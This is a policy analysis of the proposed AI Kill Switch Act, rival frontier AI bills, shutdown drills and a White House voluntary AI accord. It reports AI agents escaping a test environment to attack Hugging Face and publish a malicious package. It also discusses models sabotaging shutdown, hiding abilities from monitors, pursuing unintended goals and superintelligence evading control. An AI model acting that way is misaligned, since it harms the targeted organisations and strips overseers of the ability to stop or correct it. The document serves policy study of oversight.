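Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from such systems that they run and offer to others.

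If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, that sum pays for very roughly 10^26 operations, so the bill would initially cover much the same models as the other two. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and if the price halved, a developer could do twice as much training before the law applied. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this in its required annual update of the definitions. The revenue test leaves a bigger gap, because a company that built a superintelligence for its own use and sold nothing would be exempt.

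A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

The agency would also have to consider requiring milder responses to milder dangers, such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. If a model that schedules ambulances started ignoring instructions, for example, switching it off at once could do more damage than the fault, so it would be better to return the work to last year's model first.

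The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists several kinds:

- a model sabotages a lawful order to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
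- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Most of these can happen before anyone gets hurt, so the secretary could act earlier than the Frontier Act would allow. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would have to save the model's weights and records for investigators, and officials would check that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

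The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, five times as long as the Frontier Act allows. That is too long for an event that may be over in three days, as the attack on Hugging Face was.

The bill might not have required OpenAI to report that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the term covers the whole episode. Lieu cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill. To ensure that the bill covers similar attacks, Congress should limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

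The two House bills might also conflict. If Congress passed both, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order meant to prevent an imminent catastrophe was invalid. The Frontier Act reserves that power for the commerce secretary unless another law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not.

### What a shutdown drill can prove

The Kill Switch Act requires a company to have a switch but not to practice using it. Homeland Security could add drills to its rules. In a drill, an official might tell a company on a busy weekday, without warning, to stop its newest model. Staff would have to confirm that the order is genuine, find every server running the model and give the command. Inspectors in the data centers would then watch the power meters and check that the chips had stopped.

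A successful drill would show that the order reaches someone with the authority to act, that the company knows where it is running the model, and that the shutdown switch works on those machines. Until companies practice, they may not discover that a cloud partner hosts a forgotten copy, or that the only person who can approve a shutdown is on a plane. But a few drills can't show that the switch is highly reliable, since even twenty successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

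Inspectors learn nothing from the drill about copies outside the company's control, whether the company published the weights, a thief took them or the model copied itself to a rented server. Shutting down a model also may not undo what it has already done. For example, switching off Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had published.

A drill also begins after an official has decided that the model must stop. That decision was missing in July. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. Companies could also measure how long people take to notice, decide and act by having a few agents misbehave in a sealed copy of their systems without telling the staff on duty.

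An ordinary drill also uses a model that has no reason to resist shutdown. A more demanding version would put a copy of the model in a sealed environment and tell it to keep itself running by any means available. If the switch still shut it down, the company would have some evidence that the switch works against a model of that ability, but not against a much more capable successor.

A shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach every important copy of the model. The most serious criticism of the bill is that a superintelligence would be the system most likely to prevent both. Lieu and Moran could answer that the incidents so far have involved models on their developers' own servers, where a switch does work, and that keeping one costs little compared with training a model. This is a good argument for the bill as a minimum requirement, but a company that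 passed every drill would still not have demonstrated control.

The bill could also cause trouble abroad. Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, after sudden White House restrictions worried foreign governments. AI companies can already cut off their foreign customers, so the bill would mainly change who can order a cutoff. But the bill's phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is loose enough that a hostile administration could probably find that an incident had occurred at a company it disliked. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few days would reduce the risk of such misuse without delaying an urgent shutdown.

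### A failed test under each bill

Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it next week. The model switched off its monitoring in 5 of 100 simulated tasks.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy could learn of the result by asking for it and might advise the company to wait, but the company could release the model anyway. Under the Frontier Act, the company would have to publish the result if it came from a risk assessment under its own framework, and its assessor might recommend stronger monitoring. The commerce secretary could block the release only by showing that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and five failures in a simulation would rarely be enough to show that. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company wouldn't have to report the failures to anyone, because they happened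 in structured testing.

In Europe, a company that had signed the Code of Practice would have to make the risk acceptable by its own criteria before proceeding. Under the ban bill, a federal department could refuse permission. The three milder bills would mostly give the government information and would let it intervene late. They would still be an improvement for officials who now depend on companies' goodwill, and a stricter law could build on a testing program or a body of experienced assessors.

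### Prospects

None of the three bills had come to a vote as of its latest available record. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed in June 2026 that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, had joined as a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might get the bill considered but industry opposition might still stop it.

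PolicyRisk listed the AI Kill Switch Act as in committee in late August (*AI Kill Switch Act*), and LegiScan listed the Frontier Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (*US HB9925*). The Alliance for Secure AI, which had declined to endorse the ban, backs the Kill Switch Act. Lieu told CNBC (2026) in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act "this year".

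All three bills will expire in January, along with the ban bill, unless Congress passes them first. They also compete with another AI security bill, introduced by the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's October report *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The Frontier Act's ideas probably have the best chance of returning, because the bill offers AI companies relief from state laws in exchange for federal oversight, which gives them a reason to support it.

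## The White House's voluntary accord and the case against mandatory proof

The Trump administration treats advanced AI as a national security issue, but it doesn't want to make developers prove that they can control it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The policy rests mainly on an executive order from June 2026 and a one-page accord from September. Under both, cooperation is voluntary and companies face no penalty for refusing.

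### A security order without licenses

In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". The order sets up a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

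Section 3(c) bars officials from using this part of the order as authority to create mandatory licensing. Congress could still require licenses, and officials could still restrict a model under some other power, as they have already done. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Such a restriction may be worse for a developer than licensing. A license applicant would normally know the standard and how to appeal, whereas the NSA's test is secret and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

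The briefing warns that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme also leaves a gap on control, because its test measures hacking ability and not obedience. The order would not cover a model that hacked poorly but ignored commands to shut down.

Three days later, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government asks for controllable AI when it is the customer but doesn't require it for everyone else. This may be because the administration worries mostly about people misusing or stealing AI. In the memo setting up its AI task force in the autumn, the Justice Department named foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters as the threats, according to National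 Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### What six companies promised

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its signer, while Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names its chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies promised four layers of control:

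| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How reliable the controls must be |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any faults | Whether the team can stop a training run |
| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Which tests the auditor uses, and who sees the results |
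| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes faults | What happens if they don't |

The first promise is fairly close to a duty of control, and OpenAI would have broken it in July. The auditor's task is much weaker. A company that planned to monitor only 1% of what its agents do could pass the audit because its monitoring worked as intended, even though it would probably miss an escape. The Frontier Act's assessors would instead have to judge whether the precautions were good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

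Trump called the accord morally binding, but it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord, but the burden of proving the deception would again fall on the government.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led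 by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which fits poorly with supervising companies that might need to slow down. A president can't give such a body new powers over private companies without Congress, so the Force can't compel them to show it anything.

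CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signers on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet. An auditor who starts on time could therefore spend a month at a company that hasn't yet settled its standards.

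### Talks with China

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government now uses the term for any AI, including a chatbot that helps people find government services. The order called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted a definition as broad as the administration's usage, a ban on superintelligence that relied on it would also prohibit ordinary AI such as spam filters.

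The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China announced in September is about AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. That month, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They would also set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

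No federal law requires an AI company to tell the government that its agents have escaped, so American officials could use an incident channel to warn China only about incidents that companies chose to disclose or others discovered. A mandatory reporting rule would make the channel much more valuable to both countries without requiring any developer to prove that its model was safe.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Bessent told CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but it will be hard to hold either side to it while it remains unwritten. It also concerns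 how armies use AI, not whether developers can control what they build.

The administration wants cooperation to stop well short of common rules. In February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went to a summit in India to promote American AI exports and reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

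### Would waiting for proof help China?

Trump's main objection to mandatory rules is that the United States would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. Nobody yet knows how to prove control of a very capable system, so an honest regulator might withhold permission for years while Chinese companies continued. The first superintelligence could then come from a government that Americans cannot vote out, perhaps with weaker safeguards than an American company would have used.

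The strength of this objection depends on what has to wait for the proof. If a finished model had to undergo 30 days of testing before release, its developer would lose some revenue, and perhaps what it would have learned from customers, but it could spend that month working on the next model. Waiting might even protect the lead, because rivals couldn't use customer accounts to copy a model that hadn't been released. Goldstein recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese start-ups used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude, apparently to copy its abilities.

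If developers needed proof before training, the work itself would stop, and the objection would be much stronger. Supporters of such a rule need either an agreement with China or ControlAI's argument that it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first.

The administration hasn't always protected the lead. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is close to the top of Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many H100s smugglers had brought into China. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, its main chip for those buyers. But sales on that scale could shrink the lead more than a month of testing would.

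### Expertise and the cost of compliance

Goldstein thinks that Washington is years away from agreeing on AI security rules and that for now only the companies can reduce the risks they create. He wants the leading developers to adopt common tests and jointly pay for an independent research center. The practical reason is that experts are scarce. He estimates there are about 1,100 AI safety researchers worldwide, so an agency that hired 200 of them would take nearly a fifth of the field, many of them from the companies whose systems need their research.

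But private auditors face the same shortage, and the accord has six companies seeking them by the same date. Putting the burden of proof on developers also reduces the expertise a regulator needs, because the developer does most of the experiments and the regulator only has to judge them. Judging them is still hard, but postponing the rules may not make it easier. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

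Some critics think large companies favor regulation because it keeps out competitors, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. A $10 million safety case would be a trivial expense for Google but might ruin a company with 20 employees.

The best reply to Sacks's objection is to apply such rules only to very large projects. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs very roughly $100 million in computing, and a start-up that can raise that much can probably raise another $10 million. The objection is stronger against thresholds that fall as training gets cheaper. It also applies to voluntary schemes. Under the accord, six of the largest AI companies meet regularly to set standards, and smaller developers are not included.

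Those meetings might also expose the companies to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Competitors who agree to delay products can look like a cartel even if safety is their only motive. A law requiring all of them to wait would largely remove that risk.

### Security powers in the wrong hands

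Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects that strict control of AI would concentrate power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that licensing would leave the strongest models with governments and a few large companies, which could then use them against everyone else. Security laws increase that danger because officials can hide their reasons. A president could call a critic's model uncontrollable and say the evidence is classified, leaving the critic unable to respond.

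Howard's concern is serious, but presidents can already put heavy pressure on AI companies without a licensing law. The administration made Anthropic suspend a model. In November, Jensen Huang, one of the accord's signers, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors to do so.

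A law could reduce this kind of power if it required officials to publish their reasons and let a judge review them quickly, though a badly written law would increase it. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep licensing away from the president's direct control and to limit secret evidence, but a weaker reason to have no law, because informal pressure comes with none of those protections.

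### A danger that may be distant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence isn't a single scale on which machines will pass people, and that what matters is how much power people give AI systems. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. If they are right, a law built around superintelligence would impose burdens now to prevent something that may never happen.

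Opponents of mandatory proof are persuasive about the definition of superintelligence, since the bills in London and Washington define it differently and the White House now uses the word very broadly. Their argument about timing is less reassuring, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent and needed only an internet connection and poor monitoring to do harm. A rule can also depend on a specific ability, such as escaping a sealed test environment, so that it imposes little burden until a model has that ability. This doesn't justify laws that use a low compute threshold, since they cover models whether or not they have dangerous abilities.

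Some people close to the technology expect superintelligence much sooner. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on November 22 titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it "hard to imagine" that people would stay in control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Executives have commercial reasons to exaggerate what they are building, but warning customers that they may lose control of the product is unlikely to help sell it.

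### What the companies asked for and which promises last

Some of the signers had asked for stronger measures than the accord contains. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The accord requires an external auditor but doesn't require the auditor to work inside the company, and it doesn't commit the signers to slowing down.

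Anthropic has let in evaluators from METR, and OpenAI has let in evaluators from Apollo. This is progress, and it came much faster than a law would have. But either company could refuse to renew the arrangement after a damaging report.

AI companies made similar voluntary safety commitments earlier, to the Biden White House, starting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, they earned about half the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, which is expensive. The scores may be too harsh, since a company could guard its weights well and say little about it, but then the public couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise.

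A developer can change its safety promises, as Anthropic has done. Its safety policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change openly and did not need outside approval.

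The new condition makes sense for a single company, because stopping alone might let a less careful developer take the lead. It works badly if every company adopts it. When two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if each would prefer that both did. Pauses would be least likely in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. A legal duty that covered both developers would solve this within one country, but not between countries.

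Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work for weeks in the summer, after Anthropic had weakened its pledge. By then, their agents had already broken into other organizations. This suggests that companies will accept a short, costly delay when a problem is obvious and embarrassing. We still don't know whether they would stop for a year because nobody could show that the next model was controllable.

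The signers acknowledged in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps". But the accord doesn't specify how much control is enough, so if Congress copied the text into law unchanged, the government could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor but not for having weak controls that worked as intended.
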